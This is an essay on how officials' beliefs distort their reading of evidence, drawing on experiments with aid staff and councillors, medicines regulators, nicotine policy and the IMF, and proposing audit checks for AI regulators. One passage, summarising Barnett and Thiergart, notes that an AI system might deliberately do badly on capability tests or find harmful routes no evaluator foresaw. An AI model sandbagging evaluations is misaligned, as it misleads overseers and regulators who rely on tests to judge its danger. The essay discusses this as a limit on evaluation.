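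The other staff saw the same four numbers in a story about the minimum wage. Some regions of a country had raised it and others had not, and the table showed in how many of each the incomes of the poorest 40 percent rose or fell. For about half the readers of each story, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

Sixty-five percent of those who read about the skin cream answered correctly, but only 45 percent did when the subject was the minimum wage. That is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, which is possible because the obvious shortcuts lead to the wrong answer.

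The researchers also asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (there should be larger income differences as an incentive to work). When the numbers showed that a higher minimum wage had hurt the poor, the strongest egalitarians were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read them correctly than people in the middle of the scale. When the numbers showed that it had helped the poor, the strongest believers in incentives were 7.2 points less likely to read them correctly. Neither group's views made a detectable difference to how they read the skin cream table.

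A likely explanation is that beliefs affect when people stop checking. A reader who sees the 223 and likes the conclusion it suggests has no reason to keep checking. Someone who dislikes it works out the percentages and finds the mistake. Both may think they have read the table honestly.

Ideology can explain only part of the 20-point gap between the two stories. The researchers estimate that even people whose views fitted the numbers perfectly would have read the minimum wage table correctly only about half the time. That story was more complicated, and some readers may have answered from what they knew about economics instead of from the table. The differences of 6 and 7 points are therefore a better guide to the effect of ideology. Staff with economics degrees did better on both tables, but their accuracy seems to have fallen about as much as everyone else's when the subject changed.

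An AI regulator could easily encounter the same four numbers. Suppose hired attackers fail 223 times and succeed 75 times against a new filter, and fail 107 times and succeed 21 times against the old one. An official who favours the new filter could truthfully report that it stopped twice as many attacks, even though it let through 25 percent of the attacks it faced and the old one let through only 16 percent.

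Banuri and colleagues also found that wording changed what the staff recommended. They described a disease that would infect 12,000 people, and two treatments. One would save 4,000 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Only 22 percent of the staff who read this version chose the gamble. Other staff read that 8,000 people would die under the first treatment, with the second also described in terms of deaths, and 65 percent of that group chose the gamble.

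A reasonable person could choose either the certain outcome or the gamble. But if an official's choice depends on whether someone describes the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, it doesn't come from a settled view about risk. The comparison is flawed because the version about saving lives didn't specify what would happen to the others, and some readers may have assumed they would recover. Still, a regulator who reads that a safeguard blocks 98 percent of attacks could usefully restate this as 2 percent getting through, and see whether she still feels the same about the safeguard.

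### Danish councillors and the effect of more evidence

In November 2014 researchers sent tables of data to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. One table showed how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. The correct answer was the school where 84 percent of parents were satisfied; at the other, 75 percent were. When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics.

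Other councillors saw the same numbers for a public school and a private school. Danish politicians have long argued about whether private companies should provide public services, and the councillors' views now made a large difference to how accurately they read the numbers. In this test and a similar one on road maintenance, those whose views the numbers most supported were right 84 to 98 percent of the time, compared with only 38 to 61 percent for those whose views the numbers most contradicted. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

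The researchers also tested whether more evidence would help. They gave councillors figures on how many patients had recovered at a public and a private rehabilitation centre, for one, three or five kinds of injury. One centre did better on every kind, with a success rate of about 83 percent, compared with 75 percent at the other.

The extra figures made the councillors' beliefs matter more. When the private centre was better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents grew from 28 points with one kind of injury to 50 points with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the answer, whose accuracy rose from about 77 percent to 92 percent, while the accuracy of those who disliked it hardly changed.

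This finding is less secure than the one about schools. Going from one kind of injury to five had a statistically significant effect when the private centre was better, but not when the public one was. Ordinary Danes who took the same test two years later did not show this effect, although their beliefs affected their reading about as much overall. The extra rows also required more arithmetic, and a tired reader may check only the figures that look promising. Five rows that each need a calculation may therefore persuade an opponent less than one row with the percentages already worked out.

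Some councillors may have answered from what they knew about real schools, since the researchers had told them the figures were invented. That would be a sensible way to judge schools in general, but the question was only about what these figures showed. A councillor can doubt private schools and still report that this one did better.

### Officials who read the numbers correctly

Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials’ motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, repeated the Danish test with Flemish government officials in Belgium and found little sign of bias. They invited all 1,556 officials with policy responsibilities, and 438 completed the survey. Almost all respondents had university degrees, and many analysed data or advised on policy.

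These officials had to recommend either a public or a private provider of road maintenance or elderly care, based on how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with each. About 11 percent chose wrongly when the providers were unlabelled. When the providers were labelled, the error rate was 10.8 percent if the private provider was better and 5.5 percent if the public one was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officials' views on private companies did not reliably predict their errors. One comparison was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction: supporters of public services did relatively well at recognising a better private provider.

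The Flemish officials made few errors, which makes bias hard to detect. Only about 12 people misread the table in which the private provider was better, and about six misread the other. When a task is so easy that nearly everyone gets it right, people's beliefs can have little effect on the answers. Migchelbrink and colleagues recognise this problem and accept that their sample may have been too small for some of the tests. They also suspect that the choice between public and private providers didn't stir strong feelings, since many Flemish services mix the two.

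In a second test, the researchers varied how interested politicians were in the officials' advice. They expected political attention to make officials more careful, but it had no clear effect on accuracy or bias.

Two American experiments give more reason for optimism. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans and others Democrats. The policymakers shifted their beliefs and preferences toward the evidence whichever side it helped.

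Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. The experiment used two policies that conservatives tend to favour, such as "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws, and two that liberals tend to favour, such as rent control. Some officials read strong evidence for a policy, drawn from several large studies, and others read weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

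Ideology had a less consistent effect on how the officials rated the evidence. Conservatives were less persuaded than liberals by evidence on cash assistance, even when it was strong. On rent control, they were more likely to find weak evidence convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. The 232 officials who volunteered may have been more interested in research than those who ignored the invitation.

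### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the three tests that asked officials or politicians to read numbers.

| People tested | Correct with neutral labels | Correct with political labels |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank and UK aid staff | 65% | 45% |
| Danish city councillors | 73–77% | 84–98% if the answer suited their views, 38–61% if it did not |
| Flemish officials | About 89% | 89% if the private provider was better, 94.5% if the public one was |

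Part of the difference probably comes from how hard people found the task. The Flemish officials made few mistakes on tables without political labels, so most of them must have worked out the percentages. More than a third of the World Bank and aid staff misread the skin cream table, which suggests that many relied on shortcuts even when the topic wasn't political. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Danish councillors did better than the aid staff on neutral tables, yet their beliefs affected their answers much more.

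The results also depend on whether the topic divides the people being studied. The minimum wage divides people who work on poverty, and private provision of public services divides Danish councillors. But a Flemish official who deals daily with charities, companies and public agencies may not care which of them maintains a road.

A person's job is a poor guide to how well they will read a particular table. The World Bank and aid staff still showed an effect of ideology, although they were civil servants, who learn to leave their views out of their work. The Danish politicians were no more biased overall than Danish citizens, even though politicians win elections partly by holding firm views.

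The American experiments also differed in measuring whether policymakers changed their opinions after Lee gave them findings that experts had already interpreted. An official might misread a table of raw counts and still accept a clear summary of it. She might also change her opinion in the right direction, but by too little, as the invented sceptic did when she counted her prior twice. So these results show that officials respond to evidence they dislike, but not that they give it full weight.

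A regulator who relies on summaries depends on the person who writes them. If an adviser misreads a table, a minister who trusts him will adopt the mistake without seeing the numbers.

### Reading evidence about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used the same method with evidence about AI. They tested German citizens, not officials, with 1,692 in one study and 2,464 in another. The citizens compared AI with people or ordinary machines in three jobs. One table showed the number of satisfied applicants for parking permits, another the number of safe test drives, and a third the number of correct predictions that a prisoner would not commit another serious crime. Some participants saw labels such as "artificial intelligence" and "specialized clerks", while others saw only neutral labels.

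The researchers had already measured how people felt about AI, including whether it excited them or seemed sinister. With neutral labels, these feelings made little difference. When the labels on the parking permit table mentioned AI, people were about 20 points more likely to read it correctly if the answer strongly matched their feelings, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly contradicted them. The pattern for self-driving cars was similar. For the prison predictions, people did worse when they disliked the answer but not clearly better when they liked it.

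Opinions about whether government rules for AI should be stricter mattered less. They clearly affected only the prison predictions, where accuracy fell by up to 15 points among people who disliked the answer. The effect may look weaker partly because the researchers measured these opinions with a single question, and such a rough measure can hide some of the effect. They had written several questions, but the answers didn't correlate well enough to combine.

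The result still suggests that asking officials whether they support regulation would not be enough to identify their biases. Two officials could both want strict rules, one because he is fascinated by AI and wants it to succeed, the other because she is afraid of it. If they resemble these citizens, they would tend to misread evidence about an AI system in opposite directions.

None of the experiments described here tested people who regulate AI. A regulator normally has days rather than a few minutes to study a table, and a company's lawyers will look for her mistakes. The extra time and scrutiny should catch simple arithmetic errors. But AI evaluations contain many more numbers than the tables in these experiments, and the extra time could help her find reasons for the answer she prefers. Experiments in which officials discuss or justify their answers have had mixed results.

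### Disagreement at the Dutch medicines board

Experiments with one correct answer can't show what happens when experienced regulators disagree about a real case. For *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects* (Hoek, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2024), Joyce Hoek spent 11 months observing the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, took notes on about 40 drugs and interviewed eight of the people involved. The paper uses invented names for the drugs and the regulators.

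The board's assessors evaluate a drug by reading a dossier from the company that wants to sell it. They don't run their own trials and, unlike their American counterparts, don't routinely re-analyse the company's raw data. They know the company wrote the dossier to win approval, so they look for weaknesses it may have played down, which one assessor called "detective work". Hoek and colleagues found that where assessors looked depended on what they expected a good dossier to contain.

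Three people assessing a drug called Corzumide reacted differently to a gap in the company's charts. The company had charted how well the drug worked in some groups of patients but left the figures for another group in tables at the back. Petra and Yvonne thought this was odd, since the company had shown them those figures at an earlier meeting. Yvonne wanted to ask about it, although she admitted it was "just a gut feeling". Chris didn't see the point, because the drug so clearly lowered what it was supposed to lower.

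Chris and Yvonne had the same numbers, but Chris was judging whether the drug worked, while Yvonne was also judging whether the company had been open about its results. Her suspicion justified a closer look. It would have distorted her evaluation if she had found the figures sound but still marked down the drug's effect because of the missing chart.

The dispute over a drug called Zeranyl was about a result that seemed too good to be true. A small trial, which ended early, had found a much larger benefit than bigger trials of other drugs for the same disease. Some board members thought the assessor's report was too positive. They criticised the early ending and the outcome the trial measured, and one doubted that the drug could work in the way the company described. A colleague shared their concerns but could not find a flaw large enough to explain such a large effect.

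These board members had good reason to be suspicious, because small trials produce extreme results by chance more often than large ones. Dossiers that surprise nobody may be a greater danger, because assessors have less reason to search them for faults. One assessor described such a dossier as "essentially more of what we already knew". The study doesn't report that the board missed any faults this way, but an observer at its meetings would have had trouble noticing if it had.

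In a new trial of Noradiol, a drug already approved for another disease, slightly more patients on the drug than on placebo had a rare and serious side effect. An assessor from one country wanted to make this a major objection, which can block approval until the company resolves it. Chris, an assessor from another country, had assessed the drug before and remembered a trial at the same dose in which patients on the drug had slightly fewer of these side effects. He thought the new difference was probably chance and encouraged his colleagues to steer the other assessor away from a major objection.

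Chris had evidence that a newcomer to the drug might have lacked. But patients with a different disease may react differently, so the old trial could not fully outweigh the new one. The two assessors could have combined the figures from both trials and then discussed how similar the patients were. That would have put Chris's experience into a form his colleague could check.

People can also disagree about a result because relative and absolute terms give very different impressions of it. In another case, a board member was not convinced that a drug worked at all, because the benefit appeared in relative terms but not in absolute ones. Similarly, a safeguard that reduces dangerous answers from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 has cut them by half, but it has prevented only one dangerous answer in every 10,000.

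The study shows how disagreements arise, but not how often they lead to a bad decision. Most of the time in the meetings Hoek attended went to difficult cases, but one regulator estimated that only about one case in four takes a lot of work. Medicines agencies in different countries also reach the same conclusion about most drugs. Their assessors have the advantage of detailed trial guidelines and experience with thousands of earlier drugs.

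AI regulators depend heavily on documents that companies write. Officials at the EU AI Office, for example, may trust a developer's answers about its safeguards more when the report is tidy. This could favor a large company that can afford to present weak tests well over a small one that presents good tests badly.

### Facts and values in nicotine policy

Governments have also drawn opposite conclusions from much the same research on nicotine. British shops sell e-cigarettes to adults, and Public Health England promoted them as safer than smoking. Australia restricted the sale of e-cigarettes to pharmacies in 2024. EU law allows e-cigarettes, but since 1992 it has banned the sale of snus, a moist tobacco that people place under the upper lip. Sweden, where snus is traditional, received an exemption when it joined the EU.

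The Cochrane review of e-cigarettes, which pools trials from many countries, has found with high certainty that they help more smokers quit than nicotine patches or gum do, by roughly three or four extra people in every hundred who try. The effects of using e-cigarettes for decades are much less certain, because the products are new and most trials have followed people for no more than two years.

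The evidence on young people is harder to interpret. Surveys in Britain and Australia found that vaping among teenagers rose sharply in the early 2020s. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, which could mean that vaping leads to smoking or that the same kind of teenager is drawn to both. An official who fears a new generation of smokers will find the first explanation natural, while one who sees e-cigarettes mainly as a way to quit smoking will prefer the second.

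*Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates* (Smith, Ikegwuonu and colleagues, 2021) examines how people in Scotland argued about e-cigarettes. It draws on 121 submissions to two public consultations and interviews with people from health services, charities, universities and industry. Researchers and campaigners who had fought the tobacco industry together for years had fallen out over e-cigarettes, and some described former allies as insulting or unprofessional. Almost everyone agreed that the evidence was limited and often poor, but most still had a preferred policy and cited evidence for it, and one academic admitted that "we're all guilty of it to some degree".

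Earlier research on the British debate, which Smith and colleagues discuss, divides the participants into two camps. One wants to reduce harm to smokers and asks how e-cigarettes compare with cigarettes. The other wants to prevent new harm and asks whether e-cigarettes will attract children, make smoking seem normal again or give tobacco companies back their influence. Both camps can cite sound research because they are asking different questions, so on this account more evidence is unlikely to settle the argument.

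Smith and colleagues are more hopeful. Most of their interviewees were in an uncertain middle ground, and many of their worries were about things research could measure. People may exaggerate their open-mindedness to an interviewer, and the study left out submissions from individuals, most of whom were vapers. But the organisations' written positions also show that they did not divide into two camps on every question. Of the 25 whose representatives gave interviews, 21, including tobacco and e-cigarette companies, had supported restrictions on sales to under-18s. On advertising, 12 wanted restrictions and seven opposed them. On vaping in public places, seven wanted restrictions and ten did not.

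A hypothetical case shows how to separate facts from values. Two officials agree that open sale of e-cigarettes would help 3,000 smokers quit and lead 10,000 teenagers to start vaping. One thinks the lives saved outweigh the addiction. The other thinks a government should never let companies addict children, however much adults benefit. No trial could resolve this disagreement, because they already agree about what would happen. If they also disagreed about how many of the teenagers would go on to smoke, a good study might bring their estimates closer, and it could change the first official's mind about the policy even if it didn't change the second's.

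The EU's snus ban is hard to defend by comparing harms alone, because cigarettes kill far more of their users and are still sold across the EU. Supporters of snus point out that Swedish men smoke less than men in almost any other EU country. Swedish taxes and smoking bans may explain part of that, so it doesn't prove that lifting the ban would reduce smoking elsewhere. Defenders of the ban can also accept that snus is safer and still argue that governments should keep a new addictive product away from young people, even if they can't get rid of cigarettes, and another study of cancer rates wouldn't answer that argument.

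## Detecting distortion in an evaluation

Researchers can measure bias in an experiment because they know the correct answer. An auditor of a real evaluation seldom knows whether the safety measure works, so she has to look for distortion in how the regulator reached its conclusion. She can use six checks. The first two need little more than the regulator's own documents, while the others need volunteers, other agencies' records or interviews with staff. A suspicious pattern found by any of these checks may have an innocent explanation, which she should look for before she blames a background commitment.

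### List the assumptions

The auditor starts from the regulator's conclusion and writes down what must be true for the evidence to support it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out these assumptions for tests meant to show that an AI model has no dangerous abilities. Evaluators think of ways the model could cause harm, design a simpler task to stand in for each, and try to get the model to do the task. If the model fails, they infer that it couldn't cause the harm either.

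This inference is sound only if the evaluators thought of every important route to harm, a model that fails the simpler task can't do the real one, and the evaluators got the model to perform at its best. The second assumption would be false if, for example, a model that can't write a hacking program could still get into a network by tricking an employee out of a password. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before the danger arrives.

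"Declare and Justify" (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind evaluations of existing AI systems: that evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and that testing has brought out the system's full capabilities. The paper argues that evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a human criminal, because experts can work out what criminals would try. It argues that evaluators currently have no way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no person considered or deliberately do badly on the test. It proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them, and that outside experts review the justifications.

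*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 10 percent for stating the assumptions behind its processes for assuring that a model is safe, and zero for evidence that those processes are sufficient. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, found that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on assumptions the evaluator made, and they offer an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers can record those assumptions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. A regulator who concludes from a test that a model is harmless has therefore assumed something the test didn't show.

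An unstated assumption suggests distortion if the conclusion depends on it and the regulator would have challenged it had it supported the opposite conclusion. Suppose testers fail to get a model to help make a weapon, and an official concludes that it can't. When attackers in another trial fail to get past a filter, she dismisses the result, saying they probably didn't try hard enough. Both results depend on how hard people tried, but she questioned their effort only when she disliked the result.

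An assumption may be missing for innocent reasons, since nobody can write down every one. The regulator may have left it out because everyone in the field accepts it, or because publishing it would help attackers, an exception that Barnett and Thiergart also allow. The auditor should ask the regulator for the missing assumption, in confidence if necessary, before holding the omission against anyone.

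### Compare the proof demanded of similar measures

For the second check, the auditor looks for two measures with similar costs and similar consequences if they fail, only one of which suits the regulator's commitments. She records who had to supply the evidence for each, what kind of study the regulator accepted, and how often it asked for more. If an agency accepted a developer's two-page description of its own monitoring but wanted two years of data before considering outside audits, the difference is worth investigating.

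*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a similar difference. The IMF monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn countries of trouble, but it gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Its economists believed that crises were unlikely in rich countries. One IMF unit covered both Ireland and Britain, but it pointed out risks in Ireland that it didn't discuss for Britain.

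The IMF Independent Evaluation Office did not accept a lack of data as a main reason for the failure. It pointed out that IMF staff had warned about some poorer countries, and praised the financial systems of some rich ones, despite scarce data. In a formal response to the report (IMF 2011), staff objected that missing information, for example about risks that banks kept off their balance sheets, had severely hampered their analysis. They could be right that the data were too poor to support a warning, but then the data could not support their praise either.

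Demanding more evidence for one measure than another is justified if the difference reflects unequal consequences, as it did when Frances Kelsey asked for more evidence on thalidomide. The auditor can test an agency's reason for unequal demands by checking whether the agency applied it to other measures. If the agency says it wanted more proof for outside audits because they are expensive, she can check whether it required as much proof for other expensive measures. She should also decide how to choose pairs for comparison before she reads the files, because almost any agency will look inconsistent if she searches long enough for the worst pair.

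### Give assessors the same dossier with one detail changed

The label-swapping experiments changed a few words on a table of numbers, and an auditor can use the same method on a whole dossier. She takes a closed or invented case, so that no real decision depends on it, and makes two versions that differ only in who is said to have proposed the measure. She then randomly assigns each assessor one version and tells them afterwards what she was testing.

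Suppose 40 assessors take part. Of the 20 who read that a university designed a filter, 14 accept it. Of the 20 who read that an AI company designed it, eight do. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one panel to the next, gives a range for the true effect:

gap = 14/20 − 8/20 = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) = 0.15

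95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.006 to 0.594

The company's name might therefore have reduced support for the filter by anywhere from 1 to 59 percentage points. Even the lower figure is too high, because this formula is only approximate for so few people. An exact calculation uses the fact that 22 of the 40 assessors accepted the filter. If the same 22 would have accepted either version, assigning the versions at random would still produce a gap of 30 points or more, in either direction, about 11 percent of the time. The auditor hasn't shown that the name mattered, but she has a reason to run a larger test.

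The next table shows how many assessors she would need for the approximate interval to exclude zero 80 percent of the time, assuming about 55 percent of them accept the filter overall.

| True effect of the name | Assessors needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 40 points | About 20 |
| 30 points | About 40 |
| 20 points | About 95 |
| 10 points | About 385 |

An auditor who shows each version of a dossier to 20 assessors would detect a true effect of 10 points only about one time in ten. When she did detect it, she would overestimate it, because with so few assessors the confidence interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is at least about 30 points. Few agencies have hundreds of assessors, but an auditor can give each of 40 people ten different dossiers, with the names assigned at random, and collect 400 judgements. Even then, she will learn how the name affects the group, but not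 which assessors it influenced.

A clear gap may not be due to distortion, because the company's name can be relevant evidence. If the company has hidden failed tests before, an assessor has good reason to doubt its dossier. The auditor can control for this by describing the same record of honesty in both versions.

She can also keep the name and reverse the result, so that the filter works in one version and fails in the other. She should then ask assessors to grade the trial's methods separately from its conclusion. A surprising result may deserve a closer look, but both versions describe the same number of attackers working for the same number of hours. If assessors call the trial too small only when the filter fails, their opinion of the result has affected their grade for the method.

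### Compare agencies that saw the same evidence

When two agencies reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, something other than the evidence caused the difference. Drug regulators' decisions can often be compared this way because companies often apply to both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) covers 107 drugs that both agencies ruled on between 2014 and 2016.

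The EMA's and FDA's first decisions matched for 91 percent of the drugs. Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* reports that when the decisions differed, it was mainly because the agencies drew different conclusions about effectiveness from the same data or because the companies had submitted different data. Agreement rose to 98 percent after companies resubmitted applications or asked the agencies to reconsider. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reports that the agencies still disagreed on only two drugs, both approved by the EMA but not the FDA.

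High agreement is less impressive when both agencies approve nearly everything. Two agencies that each approved 95 percent of drugs at random would agree about 90 percent of the time. The agencies' schemes for giving promising drugs extra help during development provide a harder test. *Considering Global Development?* examined 176 products for which companies had asked both agencies for this help. The agencies agreed on 112 of them, or 64 percent, while coin tosses would have produced about 50 percent agreement. Companies make these requests early, when there is less evidence, so prior beliefs count for more.

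The researchers also looked for innocent explanations by checking internal records for 58 products on which the agencies had disagreed. Only seven companies had sent the two agencies different data. In four of the remaining cases, patients in one region already had other treatments, and in 13 the main reason was a difference in the schemes' policies. An auditor looking for distortion could set those 24 cases aside and read the agencies' reasoning on the other 34.

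Someone without access to internal records can still roughly compare the evidence that different regulators received. For *New drug submissions in Canada*, researchers classified the evidence companies submitted to three regulators as similar, different or impossible to determine, based on details such as the number of main trials, their design and the patients enrolled. An auditor of AI agencies would also need to know whether the agencies tested the same version of a model with the same safeguards switched on, and should check that both made a decision. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) traces part of a growing transatlantic gap in drugs for rare diseases to drugs that the FDA approved and the EMA did not authorise. A drug can lack EMA authorisation because the EMA refused it or because the company never applied.

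The agencies also disagreed about aducanumab. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* describes how the EMA rejected the drug on the same two trials, because of abnormalities on patients' brain scans and because it saw too little evidence that removing amyloid helped patients. The agencies disagreed partly about how much proof a drug for a desperate disease should need, and partly about whether losing amyloid predicts slower decline, which is a question of fact. An auditor could ask each agency what evidence it relied on to answer that factual question.

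Agreement between agencies does not show that their evaluations are undistorted either. Two agencies can approve the same drug for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* found such differences in 19 of 28 European approvals of cancer drugs, even though the agencies had used the same main trials. Agencies can also share a mistaken belief. Before the financial crisis, the IMF largely agreed with the American and British authorities that those countries' banks were sound, partly because IMF staff deferred to the authorities.

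### Score past forecasts

A regulator who rejects a measure because it "won't work" has made a forecast, and an auditor can compare such forecasts with what happened. If the regulator recorded probabilities, the usual method is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the measure worked and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

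Suppose an official prefers voluntary measures. Over several years, she gave each of ten voluntary measures an 80 percent chance of working and each of ten binding measures a 30 percent chance, but half of each group worked.

| Measures | Her forecast | Worked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voluntary | 80% | 5 | 0.34 |
| Ten binding | 30% | 5 | 0.29 |

The official's scores are worse than if she had always answered 50 percent, but the direction of her errors matters more for an audit. She was 30 points too optimistic about the measures she liked and 20 points too pessimistic about the others. An official who was merely bad at forecasting would probably err in both directions within each group.

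She may also have been unlucky. If her forecasts were sound and the measures succeeded or failed independently, there was about a 3 percent chance that five or fewer of the voluntary ones would work, and about a 15 percent chance that five or more of the binding ones would. In practice, regulators also rarely learn what a rejected measure would have done, so the auditor may have to look for another country that adopted it.

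Many records contain no predictions specific enough for a reviewer to score. For example, the IMF described the financial system as "strong and resilient" and listed risks without estimating how large they were. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody yet has a track record of forecasting what new AI models will be able to do, and that there may not be many generations of models before dangerous ones appear.

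An auditor should be careful with impressive records too. The IMF ran a regular exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. In September 2007 it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. This is a good sign, but an exercise that flagged every country would have had the same record, so the auditor also needs to count the flagged countries that had no crisis.

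### Trace what happened to dissent

For the last check, the auditor traces each serious objection to the regulator's view through the organisation. She records when someone raised it, who received it, how they answered and whether anything changed. The IMF evaluation is a good model because its team reviewed internal and public documents, interviewed staff and officials, held focus groups, and relied on findings that several independent sources supported.

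The team found plenty of dissent. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, warned a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website, but according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, nobody followed it up, and it didn't influence the IMF's work programme or its main reports. In 2006 most internal reviewers were also unconvinced by a claim in one of those reports that innovation was making banks "more resilient".

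The evaluators also asked why the objections had so little effect. Other departments usually commented on drafts late, after the authors had made up their minds. Several senior staff thought that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and staff saw that nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office attributed much of the failure to groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people not to challenge its basic assumptions.

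An ignored objection may simply have been a bad one. The evaluators usually heard that colleagues had neglected Rajan's warning because they thought a crisis improbable. But Rajan had himself called it a "low probability but highly costly downturn" and argued that the cost justified preparing for it, and his colleagues' answer did not address the cost. The evaluators also heard that some people resented his taking the lead on financial issues, which would be a fault in the organisation but not a background commitment.

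An auditor can learn more by also checking how the organisation treated a warning that suited its views. The IMF's main worry before the crisis was that trade imbalances would cause a sudden fall in the dollar, and it organised special talks on the imbalances with China, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the euro area. During the crisis, investors instead bought dollars for safety. The IMF had therefore been willing to act on an uncertain danger when it was of a familiar kind.

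In their response to the report, IMF staff also objected that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that colleagues had probably considered the contrarian views and wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence, and that most financial experts had also missed the crisis. They are right that the word alone explains little, and an expert who shares a profession's mistake may have reasoned carefully from bad premises. But their account would be more convincing with a record of how staff had weighed Rajan's argument, and an auditor should ask for one.

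### Why a bad outcome does not prove distortion

Audits usually follow disasters, which make earlier decisions look worse. But even a careful regulator who adopts filters that each have a 91 percent chance of working should expect about nine in a hundred to fail. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recognised this problem. It said it would not judge the IMF for failing to foresee the financial crisis, and asked instead whether staff had identified the growing weaknesses and what they had told member countries.

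The failure of an adopted measure is still some evidence that its evaluator was biased. Suppose 9 percent of the measures adopted by sound evaluators fail, compared with 30 percent of those adopted by evaluators biased towards the measure. A single failure is then about 3.3 times as likely if the evaluator was biased. An auditor who thought there was a 20 percent chance of bias should raise her estimate to about 45 percent, which is enough to justify starting an audit but not to conclude that the evaluator was biased. A success should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 16 percent, so decisions that turned out well should be audited too.

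Hindsight can also bias the tools an auditor uses. In 2009 the IMF expanded its exercise for identifying vulnerable countries to include rich ones, and staff showed that with data from 2006 it would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk. As the evaluators acknowledged, the people who designed the new version already knew which countries the crisis had hit. A fair test would apply the new version to years and countries its designers hadn't studied, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

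### The auditor's own commitments

An auditor's own commitments can also affect what she looks for, how much proof she demands and how she interprets what she finds. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern that AI could cause human extinction. They want governments to halt the development of high-risk systems unless experts judge that the assumptions very probably hold, and they believe developers can't justify several of them today. Someone who puts innovation first could use the same list and reject that default. An auditor who treats every unproven assumption as a reason to stop has therefore adopted a burden of proof as well as a checklist.

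The IMF evaluators faced similar criticism. IMF staff said the evaluators had quoted selectively, and that the full reports on Britain and the United States mentioned many of the weaknesses but misjudged how much they mattered. They also objected to the recommendation that the IMF should err more often on the side of warning about risks, because more warnings would mean more false alarms and governments might stop listening. The evaluators had studied a crisis that the IMF missed, which made the harm from missing warnings much easier to see than the harm from false alarms.

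The team also investigated unusual views further and discarded those for which it found no other support. This protects an audit from one employee's grudge, but it could also exclude the account of the only person who noticed a problem, a particular risk when the audit is about suppressed dissent. An auditor can keep unsupported views in an appendix, with a note of what evidence would confirm them.

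An auditor can reduce the effect of her own views by choosing at random which decisions to audit, before she knows how they turned out, and by including some she agrees with. If she accepts a staff shortage as the reason one agency ignored an objection, she should also accept it from an agency whose decision she dislikes, provided the evidence is as good.

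## Reducing distortion

Regulators can protect an evaluation from their background commitments, and the simplest protections have to be in place before the results arrive. Similarly, a teacher who writes her marking scheme before she reads the essays can't adjust it afterwards to suit a pupil she likes. These remedies keep background commitments out of the parts of an evaluation where they don't belong, but they don't remove the commitments, and some do harm when used in the wrong setting.

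### Fix the outcome and the threshold in advance

Before any results exist, the regulator writes down which outcome will decide the question, how she will measure it and what result will count as good enough. She then can't look through 20 outcome measures and report the one that supports her view.

The best-known comparison of results before and after such a rule comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers had registered none of those 30 in advance on the public register of trials. They had registered all 25 later trials before publication, and only two of those found a benefit on the main outcome.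 Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers could have claimed success in nearly half of the later trials if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

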